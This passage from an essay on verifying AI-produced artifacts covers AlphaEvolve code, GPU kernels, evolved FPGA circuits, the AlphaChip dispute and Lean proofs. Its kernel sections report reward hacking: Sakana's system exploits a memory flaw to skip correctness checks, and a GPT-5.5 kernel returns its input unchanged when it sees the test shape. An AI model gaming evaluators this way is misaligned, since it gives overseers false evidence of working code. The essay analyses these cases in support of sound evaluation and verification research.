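If a job would take half of a machine's free processor capacity and half of its free memory, the score is −3. If it would take half of the free processor capacity but only a tenth of the free memory, the score is −5.8. The rule therefore favours machines whose free resources the job would use up evenly, which leaves less of either stranded. Among those, it favours the machines with the most room. A reader can also see from the formula that a job requesting no memory would cause a division by zero. The formula doesn't show why equal weights on these four terms suit Google's workloads, and the evidence that they do comes from the simulator and the measurements.

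Google could have used deep reinforcement learning, training a neural network to choose machines by trial and error. Novikov and colleagues report that the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, qualities they call essential in a mission-critical system. The engineers thus made readability a requirement when they chose to search for code rather than a neural network. Unlike in the thin-triangles problem, readability did not reduce performance here. Users of AlphaEvolve can also reward readability directly by having a language model grade each program's simplicity and adding the grade to the score.

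The engineers also limited the harm a bad result could do. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that Borg has already identified as able to run the job, so a poor rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine without room for it. In the matrix-multiplication kernel, AlphaEvolve could change how the work was split into blocks, but not the arithmetic. These limits hold whether or not anyone reads the code, and they are the kind of outside boundaries Drexler had in mind.

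The attention kernel had no such boundary. A language model uses attention to relate each part of a text to the others. AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code that was meant for debugging, not for people to modify. Random tests guided the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The kernel was the least readable of the four artifacts and got the most demanding human check. The circuit was an easier case because AlphaEvolve wrote its change in Verilog, which hardware engineers already use. Other design software later found the same simplification independently.

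All these figures come from Google, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool for designing TPUs. It quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips. The post doesn't say who checked this circuit or whether anyone can now explain why it works.

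Engineers did explain the results in another Google project. Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, used AlphaEvolve to speed up a form of encryption that lets computers calculate with data they cannot read. Within 24 hours, a central operation became 2.5 times faster. The researchers traced the gain to three changes. The new kernel loads some parameters once for several passes of a loop, splits a large array so that loading overlaps with computing, and drops a conversion between number formats. Dropping the conversion nearly halved the running time of the previous version. This was safe because an earlier step keeps the values between 0 and 255. A programmer who later changed that step would need to know that the kernel relies on this range.

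The work involved no new mathematics, which may be why decoding was easier here than for most of the constructions in the previous section. A programmer still reviews the best program before merging it into the library. Gorantala and colleagues would like software to verify that the old and new code are equivalent, which would reduce the need for review, but they call this an unsolved research problem.

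### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, named after CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that the system produces kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's for common operations. The technical report, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gives a much lower median speedup of 1.34 times on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times among those, and was more than 50 times faster on a few operations.

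After Sakana published the kernels, users of the social network X tested them. One measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a speedup, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a subtle error in the code. Lange and colleagues credit a user called @main_horse with helping identify the cause. The system had found what they call a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. This happened in "a small percentage of cases" according to their report, and in "a number of cases" according to the company's statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Sakana acknowledged the problem within days and closed the loophole. In September the same six researchers introduced a stricter benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking,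 Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

*KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a hack in which a memory flaw lets a kernel that does nothing pass as correct. The reference implementation runs first and leaves the right answer in the chip's memory. The candidate kernel then runs without computing anything. If the evaluator reads the candidate's output from the same region of memory, it finds the reference's answer, records a perfect match and times the empty kernel.

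A programmer who opened a kernel like that would see the problem at once. The difficulty was that people had trusted a score from a flawed evaluator. It helped that Sakana had made its kernels public, because outsiders with no stake in the result could run them. A company that keeps its kernels private has to find such people among its own staff.

People can catch some of these hacks without reading any code. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, which takes about 137 billion operations by the ordinary method. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion such operations a second, so the job needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel with a reported time of 0.02 milliseconds can't be doing the work. A method like Strassen's would lower the limit a little, but it would still be far above 0.02 milliseconds. But the lab warns that new exploits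 keep appearing after it patches the known ones, and recommends that people carefully inspect any kernel with a high score.

### What random tests miss

Even an evaluator with no loopholes tests a kernel on only a few of its possible inputs. Suppose a kernel gives a wrong answer on one input in 1,000, and the tests draw their inputs independently and at random. The kernel passes one test with probability 0.999 and five tests with probability 0.999⁵, or about 0.995, so five tests will almost certainly miss the fault. It passes 1,000 tests with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An engineer needs about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. A heavily used kernel may run a million times on inputs of the same kind and return about 1,000 wrong answers.

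This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the inputs the kernel will meet in use. If they don't, more tests may not help at all. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found an example in a kernel for ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The standard test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the shape used in the tests and, if so, returned it unchanged. The kernel passed, with a reported speedup of 374 times, and would have passed any number of further tests of the same kind.

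Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore test each kernel on the original inputs and on the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and count it as correct only if it passes all four tests. They also correct the speed metric, because the standard benchmark left off TF32, a PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on modern Nvidia chips with little loss of accuracy. Engineers can switch TF32 on with one line of code, so a kernel could look fast just by using a feature that PyTorch users already had.

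With both corrections, the average speedup of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88, making them slower than PyTorch on average. GPT-5.5 was the best of the seven models tested, which were all available in May 2026 and had no chance to revise their work. Newer models working as agents may do better. On kernels that combine several operations, nearly all of the drop came from the TF32 setting, and very little from the extra inputs. Many of the kernels were therefore correct, but people had misjudged what the speedup meant.

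Some faults depend on timing rather than on the input. To multiply large matrices, a kernel typically copies a piece of each into fast memory that many threads share, multiplies the pieces, and then copies the next pieces over them. Before copying over the old pieces, it needs a barrier, an instruction that makes the threads wait for one another. Without it, a fast thread may overwrite numbers that a slow one is still reading, an error called a data race. On one chip the slow thread may happen to finish in time on every test, and the kernel may fail only after someone moves it to another chip.

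### What equivalence proofs add

An equivalence proof shows that a kernel and its reference give the same output for every allowed input, not just those tested. It can also rule out data races. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, presented Volta, which they call the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta is sound, meaning it never certifies a kernel that differs from the reference. For a defined class of kernels it is also complete, meaning it can certify every correct one. *ProofWright* (2025) used language models to help prove that AI-written kernels have no data races or illegal memory accesses and compute the right function.

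In *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), AI agents write the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. The system starts from a mathematical model of the GPU and each of its operations, which experts check once for each programming language. A fixed translator then turns the kernel's text into a statement about this model. The system first proves that no two threads conflict over the same memory. An agent then divides the kernel into manageable segments and proves that the segmented version behaves like the original. Finally, agents prove that the segments together compute what the PyTorch reference computes. Lean rejects any false proof an agent writes, though an agent may still fail to find a valid one.

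Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five of the more complex kernels in the main trial, and the smaller model GLM 5.3 proved 10 of 12 simpler ones. Zhang, Nie and colleagues also introduced 42 errors into verified kernels, one at a time, for example by deleting a barrier or changing a plus to a minus, and LARK rejected every altered kernel. They then tried ten kernels from popular open-source software, most of it for serving language models. LARK verified nine and found a data race in the tenth. The program discards the value read in the race, so the race was harmless and no test of the output would have revealed it. Nine of the ten kernels had needed small changes in meaning before LARK could handle them, such as treating a 64-bit number as a 32-bit one, so the theorems apply to the adapted versions.

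These proofs treat numbers as exact, so they don't cover rounding or overflow, which Zhang, Nie and colleagues leave to ordinary tests. They also don't guarantee that a kernel stays within its allotted memory. The proofs depend on how well the model of the chip matches real hardware, which the researchers checked by running each operation on random inputs. They therefore still rely on random testing, but of the chip model rather than the kernel, so people can do the testing once and reuse the result.

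Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026), in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, dealt with rounding directly and found errors that proofs about exact numbers miss. Computer arithmetic has both a positive and a negative zero. Claude Opus 5 wrote a ReLU step that replaced numbers below zero with zero. Negative zero doesn't count as below zero, so the step returned it unchanged, while the reference returned positive zero. The proof failed, and the model eventually corrected the kernel. GPT-5.6 Terra used a function that ignores NaN (the marker for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero), while the reference passed NaN on. All five of its attempts failed.

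An engineer still has to decide whether such a difference matters. A negative zero rarely does, but a missing NaN could matter a lot because it can hide evidence that a training run has gone wrong. A proof can also fail when the kernel is correct. One of Opus 5's versions agreed with the reference on every input, but the software couldn't prove it.

Browne and colleagues tried 30 problems. With Opus 5, they proved equivalence for all 30 and the absence of memory errors and races for 23, with 22 passing both. The equivalence proofs apply to a version of the kernel that runs one step at a time, so they depend on the kernel being translated correctly into that version. They also treat functions such as the exponential as unknown, and hold only if the kernel and the reference use the same one. Browne and colleagues warn that a certificate covers only the stated specification and assumptions,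 and could give people unearned confidence in code that runs under other conditions.

### AI-written kernels in production

Companies already use machine-generated kernels without waiting for proofs that they are correct. KernelEvolve generates kernels for Meta's ad-ranking models, which make hundreds of trillions of predictions a day on chips from Nvidia, AMD and Meta. Meta's team reports speedups of up to 17 times over PyTorch and says that development now takes hours instead of weeks. The system produced correct kernels for 160 operations on each of three kinds of hardware. It also passed all 250 KernelBench problems, but the fake ReLU kernel shows that passing that benchmark's standard tests can be weak evidence that a kernel is correct.

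Even a correct kernel of ordinary speed can be very useful to Meta. If a single operation has no kernel for a new chip, engineers may have to run part of the model on separate servers or delay the launch.

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) reports less favourable results. Its benchmark takes 30 operations and their real-world input sizes from records of more than 10,000 accelerators in service. The best of six coding agents reached only 10.7% of the hardware's theoretical maximum speed, and none matched the kernels already in use. The two results can both be true, because Meta compared its kernels with PyTorch and built a system around its own hardware, whereas the benchmark compared general coding agents with kernels that engineers had tuned for production.

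More people will soon face these choices. AlphaEvolve has been available to all Google Cloud customers since July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Those customers supply their own evaluators, and many will have less experience with reward hacking than Google or Sakana.

### What engineers still have to understand

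There is a good case that engineers don't need to understand a kernel if they understand its test. Kernels are soon replaced because, according to Meta's team, new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes earlier optimizations obsolete. Naur judged understanding partly by whether programmers could modify a program, but engineers who can generate a new kernel from the same reference may never need to modify the old one. The reference is often a few readable lines, and it outlasts many kernels. If a proof shows that the kernel matches the reference, reading the kernel adds little confidence that it is correct.

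However, a proof that a kernel matches its reference is worthless if the reference is wrong. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, removed 43 KernelBench tasks as unsuitable, some because the output hardly depended on the input. One pattern was to apply softmax, which turns a list of numbers into fractions that add up to 1, and then take the average. For a list of ten numbers, the answer is always 0.1. The Stanford lab repaired many such tasks, but Zhang, Yu and colleagues later found three whose correct output is always zero. A kernel that wrote zeros without reading its input would pass every test on these three tasks and could be proved equivalent to the reference.

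Understanding the test also takes considerable knowledge of kernels. Someone had to know that memory can still hold an old answer, that practitioners switch on TF32, and that threads can overwrite each other's data. Engineers have mostly learned this by writing and debugging kernels. If they stop, they may gradually lose the knowledge they need to write good tests. Chan and colleagues raise the same worry about automated research in general. None of the sources here measures whether this has started.

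Most of the faults in these cases would have been obvious to an expert who opened the kernel. The missing barrier is an exception. It is easy to overlook among 300 similar lines, so a proof is a better safeguard there than a careful reader. Overall, these cases give little support to the view that people lose understanding because artifacts are unreadable. The more serious risk is that people stop examining the evaluator, especially as agents begin to write parts of it. In LARK, an agent translates the PyTorch reference into Lean. Zhang, Nie and colleagues test the translation against the original and note that people can audit it separately, but no proof covers it. If the translation is wrong in a way the tests miss, Lean will certify kernels that compute the wrong function.

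## Chip and circuit layouts that no designer drew

Engineers can test a kernel mostly by feeding it inputs, because the makers of the hardware it runs on guarantee the arithmetic. A physical circuit also has to work when it gets hot, when a slightly different chip replaces the one in the laboratory, and when other equipment is running nearby. No test covers every combination of these conditions, but engineers who know why a circuit works can often predict what it will do in the untested ones. The claim that a checked artifact needs no explanation is therefore hard to defend for circuits.

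Designers could read AlphaEvolve's change to a TPU's arithmetic circuit, which was written in the language they already use. Other searches have had much more freedom, and the most extreme example is thirty years old.

### A tone detector evolved on a real chip

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, let a search program configure a chip with almost no restrictions. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small cells that software can rewire. Each cell normally acts as a logic gate, which combines signals standing for 0 or 1. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other (Thompson, 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*).

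The task would have been trivial with a clock to time the input, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell responds in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The search used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, whose wiring and functions depend on 1,800 bits.

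1. A computer generates 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loads each string onto the chip and plays ten half-second tones, five of each pitch, in random order.
3. It measures the average output voltage during each tone. The score is essentially the gap between the average for one pitch and the average for the other.
4. The best string survives unchanged. The program makes the other 49 by recombining strings, favouring those with high scores, and flipping two or three bits in each on average.
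5. The computer returns to step 2 with the new strings.

Thompson had to design the metric carefully. His earlier experiments had scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, and they failed because small improvements did not raise the score. He also had to calibrate the score so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would get zero, because the search otherwise got stuck on such circuits.

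The experiment ran for 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks, almost all of it spent playing tones. As an independent check, Thompson watched the output on an oscilloscope. It switched cleanly between the two voltages with no visible delay.

Thompson then tried to find out which parts of the circuit mattered. He traced the wires and found that about half of the cells and connections had no connected path to the output. He also used a program that froze cells at constant values, one at a time, and kept each one frozen if the score did not fall. This left 32 unfrozen cells. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case much worse. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Someone reading an ordinary circuit diagram, which shows only connections,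 would see no reason to include them.

A logic gate is an amplifier built from a few transistors. Designers follow rules that let each gate settle at 0 or 1 before anything else uses its output, so they can ignore the voltages in between. Thompson's metric didn't reward circuits for following these rules, and the search could use any behavior of the silicon. He wrote that the waveforms partway through the run would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer".

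Gordon and Bentley's review *On Evolvable Hardware* reports that Thompson and Paul Layzell spent months analysing the circuit and still could not explain all of it. They found that it responded to the length of each high pulse in the input. No signal they could observe changed during a pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, the output took the value that matched its length. Something in the chip was timing the pulse, perhaps a stray charge slowly leaking away, but neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. They could explain how the circuit turned a tiny initial difference into a steady output. They could also explain that the unconnected cells mattered because they lay on or beside the paths of signals whose delays were critical.

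Even this partial understanding was useful. An unclocked circuit might work for hours and then slip into some other pattern of behaviour, and the search's five-second tests of each candidate could not have revealed this. Thompson and Layzell showed that every high pulse forces the logic back to the same stable state within about 20 nanoseconds, so errors are very unlikely to build up. A test would have had to be extremely long to give the same assurance.

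### Other temperatures and other chips

During the search, the chip's temperature stayed within about five degrees of 31°C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. In the heat, the output for the high tone sometimes dropped briefly to zero when it should have stayed at 5 volts. In the cold, the output for the low tone sometimes rose to 5 volts when it should have stayed at zero. The circuit kept time only through physical properties that vary with temperature, which explains the errors in hindsight, but the score had not revealed this weakness.

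When Thompson loaded the circuit into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new position, and 100 more generations of search restored perfect performance. Gordon and Bentley report that the design did not transfer properly to other chips of the same model either.

In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) used a modern FPGA to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces regular pulses, and then loaded it onto three other chips of the same make and model. It produced no measurable output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and after refrigeration at 7°C the circuit took several minutes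 to start working again.

They had also built an oscillator by hand, linking the cells in sequence so that each triggered the next. It ran on all four chips they tried, at between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz. The chips therefore differed by about 6%, which the simple design tolerated, unlike the evolved one. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because the hand-made oscillator did not have to hit a particular frequency. The evolved oscillator was also unsteady on its own chip, where its frequency could be off by up to 100 Hz.

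Thompson proposed to deal with all this, without explaining any of it, by testing every candidate on several chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Gordon and Bentley report that he continued the search from the final population of the tone experiment, using five FPGAs held at the extremes of the conditions he wanted the circuit to work under. Some robustness evolved in four of five cases.

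In a related experiment, Thompson and Layzell supplied a 6 MHz clock signal that the circuit could use or ignore, and again tested candidates under a range of conditions. The resulting circuit used the clock, and a standard digital simulator reproduced its behaviour exactly, even though nobody had required a circuit that could be simulated. The clock and the demand for robustness seem to have kept the search from relying on the peculiarities of a single chip. The circuit still contained many brief stray signals of a kind that human designers avoid.

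These results come from a few experiments on small circuits, and research of this kind nearly stopped when the manufacturer discontinued Thompson's chip. But the basic finding has held up. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a replication of his experiment that evolved a new tone detector on current hardware.

### How Google's method places the blocks of a chip

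Chip floorplanning, the arrangement of components on a chip, gives a search much less freedom. A block of a modern chip contains up to a few hundred macros (large components, mostly memories) and millions of standard cells (tiny logic gates). A poor arrangement makes wires long, delays signals and leaves some areas too crowded to wire up. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) describes a method that trains a neural network to place the macros. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

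1. Software groups the standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divides the chip's surface into a grid, typically of about 30 rows and columns.
2. The network places the macros one at a time, the largest first. It can't choose a position that would overfill any part of the grid.
3. A separate program places the clusters. It treats the wires as springs that pull connected parts together, and pushes overlapping parts away from each other.
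4. The evaluator scores the finished layout, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that choices leading to good scores become more likely.

The score, or reward, is

−(wirelength) − λ × (congestion) − γ × (density).

The evaluator estimates a wire's length by adding the width and height of the smallest box around the points it connects. For a wire connecting (2, 3), (7, 4) and (5, 9) on the grid, the box is 6 squares wide and 7 high, counting both ends, so the estimate is 13. Congestion is the average crowding of wires in the most crowded tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. In the *Nature* paper, the weights on congestion and density, λ and γ, are both 0.01.

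These three quantities are stand-ins for what a chip designer ultimately wants, which is a chip that is fast, small and uses little power. Standard commercial design tools can estimate those properties, but a single evaluation can take up to 72 hours. Training takes tens of thousands of examples, and 10,000 evaluations at that rate would take 82 years, so the reward is a proxy that can be computed quickly. After the search, a commercial tool keeps the macros in place, positions the standard cells properly, and reports timing, area, power and congestion. Mirhoseini and colleagues call this output the ground truth.

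The paper compares the neural network's layouts for five blocks of a Google TPU with layouts by Google's own designers and by RePlAce, an academic placement program. According to the paper, later stages of design can't fix a layout whose slowest signal arrives much more than 150 picoseconds late, or whose congestion exceeds 1%. RePlAce failed to meet these limits on three blocks, while the network and the human designers met them on all five. The network took at most six hours per block, while the designers took months.

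On all five blocks, the slowest signal was less late in the network's layout than in the human one, but the total lateness of all signals was greater in the network's layout on three of them. The human layouts may also have gone through a slightly different version of the commercial tool. These results support calling the network "comparable to human designers" more than calling it clearly better.

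### The dispute over the baselines

The critics argue that older methods do the job at least as well. One is simulated annealing, which starts from some arrangement and makes random changes, keeping the improvements and, early on, some changes for the worse. A 2022 internal Google study known as "Stronger Baselines" found that well-implemented annealing beat the neural network. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, cross-checked this study against an independent one and concluded that Google's method lags behind human designers, annealing and commercial software. Markov also objected that the *Nature* paper withheld most of the inputs needed to produce its results and some critical steps of the method.

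Google's 2022 code release revealed some of the missing steps. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) found that the code takes as input a design in which every component already has a location, and uses those locations to group the standard cells. The *Nature* paper doesn't mention this, and the starting locations can improve the results significantly. The code also sets λ to 0.5 and γ to 1.0, which are 50 and 100 times the published values.

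Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) rejected the criticism in *That Chip Has Sailed*. They objected that the independent study was not peer reviewed, skipped the pre-training in which the network practises on other chip blocks, used too little computing power, may have stopped some training runs too early, and tested the method on older chip technology than Google's. The pre-training objection is serious because learning from earlier chips was the main idea of the *Nature* paper.

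In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) then repeated and extended the independent study. The latest version, current as of November 2025, answers most of these objections. The team used the pre-trained network that Google released in August 2024, added 7-nanometre designs, and allowed 400 rounds of training, where Google's instructions suggest 200. On the one 7-nanometre design that Google has made public, their runs scored better than Google's published reference, which is good evidence that they were running the method correctly.

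The tests covered three open-source designs, each in three chip technologies. Of the nine cases, annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven and a better proxy score in six, while AlphaChip had less total signal delay in six. On the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip after full wiring in five of six cases. The experts had spent less than 12 hours on each design. The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in 45-nanometre technology show how much the rankings can differ. Lower is better in every column.

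| Method | Proxy score | Wire after routing (metres) | Total signal lateness (nanoseconds) | Computing used (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | – |

The annealing layout had the best proxy score but the worst timing, so anyone who judged by proxy score alone would have picked it. The human experts' layout had the best timing despite having the worst proxy score. This is only one design, and the proxy score may track the real goal more closely on others.

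Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce, the program that Google claimed to have beaten in its paper. Their study tested Google's original claims, so it left out a newer option in Google's code that combines the network with another placement program, and it doesn't show how well Google's current version performs.

Google's best evidence for AlphaChip is its own use of it. *That Chip Has Sailed* states that three more TPU generations contain AlphaChip layouts, and that with each generation AlphaChip laid out a larger share of the blocks and outperformed human experts by a wider margin. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes the layouts as superhuman. A company would be unlikely to keep using a method that made its chips worse. But these blocks are confidential, so outsiders can't check how good the human layouts were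 or whether a commercial placer would have outperformed AlphaChip.

As of November 2025, neither the full data nor the full code was public. Cheng and colleagues still listed the benefits of pre-training and the method's performance on larger designs as unconfirmed. On public designs, the evidence favours the older methods, which also need far less computing. Google could still be right about its own chips, particularly if a network trained on several generations of TPU blocks has an advantage on the next generation.

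### A layout that people can read

This dispute has lasted for years, but it has little to do with opacity. A floorplan is a map of a few hundred rectangles. An engineer can see where everything is, follow a late signal along its wire and move a macro that is in the way. Nobody can say why the network put a particular memory in a particular corner, except that similar choices had scored well in training. But the critics recommend annealing even though its layouts are no easier to explain, since it arrives at them through random moves.

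A complete explanation of every AlphaChip layout would not show whether a different method could have produced a better one. Both sides of the dispute accept the output of a commercial design tool as the final measure of a layout. But only Google has the data to run this check on its own chips, so most people have to rely on its word, even though the layouts are easy to check in principle.

AlphaChip's narrow task also limits it to familiar kinds of mistakes. It arranges components that people designed to follow the ordinary rules of digital logic, and the tools that check timing rely on those rules. A bad layout usually shows up as a late signal or a crowded region. It cannot use stray charge to keep time, as Thompson's circuit apparently did.

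### Wireless circuits with arbitrary shapes

Circuits for high-frequency wireless signals are harder to take apart in this way. When signals oscillate tens of billions of times a second, the shape of a piece of metal determines which of them pass through, which bounce back and which radiate away. Designers usually start from familiar shapes, such as coils and straight lines, and adjust their dimensions.

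Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues reported a different approach in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. They divide an area of the chip into small squares, each with or without metal. Even a 16 × 16 grid allows about 10⁷⁷ shapes. An electromagnetic simulation can work out how any one shape behaves, but it is too slow to run on every candidate in a large search. The team therefore trained a neural network on simulated examples to predict a shape's behaviour from its pattern of squares. A search then looks for a pattern whose predicted behaviour matches what the engineers asked for, using the mismatch between the two as its metric. It can return a design within minutes.

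The network's predictions can be wrong, but the team could check a finished design by running the slower simulation. They also had circuits manufactured, including a broadband amplifier, and measured them. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the group at Princeton University, said that people cannot really understand the resulting shapes, but that the shapes can work better than conventional ones. He also said that human designers still have to correct some of the tool's mistakes.

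"Cannot understand" here means roughly that an engineer cannot say what each part of the layout does. In a conventional design, an engineer can point to one part that stores energy and another that splits the signal. An irregular patch of metal may have no such parts, because every square affects the whole. But the equations that govern the patch are well known, and a computer can solve them for any shape. An engineer who wants to know what happens when the metal comes out slightly too thick can run a new simulation, even if nobody has an intuitive account of the shape. Thompson and Layzell could not do this, because their simulation never reproduced the tone detector's behaviour.

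### What a measurement leaves out

Leaving a device unexplained is hardly objectionable if it will only be used in the conditions where someone measured it. Thompson's circuit worked in his laboratory, but most devices have to work elsewhere. Engineers can prepare for this in several ways without working out how the devices function.

The most direct way to check such a circuit is to measure more. Thompson's five chips show that this can work, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test. Gordon and Bentley give the example of a circuit with 80 binary inputs. Testing every combination once on a single chip at a single temperature, at a million combinations a second, would take about 38 billion years.

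Engineers can also restrict what the search may build by requiring it to follow the rules of digital design. If a circuit follows them, and the chip stays within the manufacturer's limits on temperature and timing, its gates will behave as perfect logic gates, whether or not anyone knows what the circuit as a whole is doing. But the rules can exclude circuits that use less silicon. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that, by breaking them, his circuit used far less silicon than a human designer would need for the same task.

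Simulation can cover conditions that are hard to create in a laboratory, but only if the simulator includes the relevant physics. Gordon and Bentley describe circuits that the computer scientist John Koza and colleagues evolved entirely in simulation. Some could not be built because the simulator had allowed extremely high currents. The simulated temperature was also fixed at exactly 27°C, so the search did not favor circuits that worked at other temperatures. This is a good reason to manufacture and measure samples of the wireless designs as well as simulate them.

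All these methods require someone to anticipate the condition that will matter. Temperature and manufacturing differences are obvious candidates. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes another experiment, in which a search was supposed to find a circuit that produced a signal of a certain frequency. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that the circuit met the target by acting as a radio receiver and passing on the hum of a nearby computer, rather than generating the signal itself.

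An engineer listing conditions to test would probably not have included switching off the computer across the room, although this was the obvious test once the researchers knew how the circuit worked.

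## Machine-checked proofs too long to read

A valid proof covers every case its theorem describes, whereas engineers can't test a circuit under every condition it will meet. Once a computer has checked a proof that nobody can read, people may lack only an understanding of why the theorem is true. Such proofs are therefore a good test of whether anything is wrong with leaving a correct artifact unexplained.

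The AI systems in this section are general models, mainly Anthropic's Claude, not narrow research optimizers. They can choose their own route to a proof, with varying amounts of guidance from mathematicians. The evaluator is a proof assistant, as it was when AI agents proved GPU code correct.

### What the computer checks and what people must read

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A formal proof includes even the steps that an ordinary proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in, which makes it far too tedious to check by hand. In the proof assistant Lean, a program called the kernel checks every step and accepts the theorem only if all of them are valid, regardless of who wrote the proof.

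People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. A short Lean version looks right but makes this claim for all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

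No proof of that statement could pass, so somebody would eventually notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no *n* would qualify, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of it.

A statement is fairly quick to check if it uses only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts vet. Other statements require far more reading. The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and the guide's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The strongest evidence by far that the statement is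 right is that Axiom's system proved it.

People also need to check that the formal theorem is the one in the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

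The proof assistant can have faults too. Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that could let it accept a false proof, and an AI system optimized to get proofs accepted might find another. People therefore run several independently written checkers on important results.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero. For a number *s* greater than 1, the function is the endless sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …, and mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to the complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on a single line. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

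On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude that also covers the generalized hypothesis for a family of related functions. Alpöge guided the approach but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). The proof came without an ordinary paper. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

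The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The formal statement is correct. It is part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
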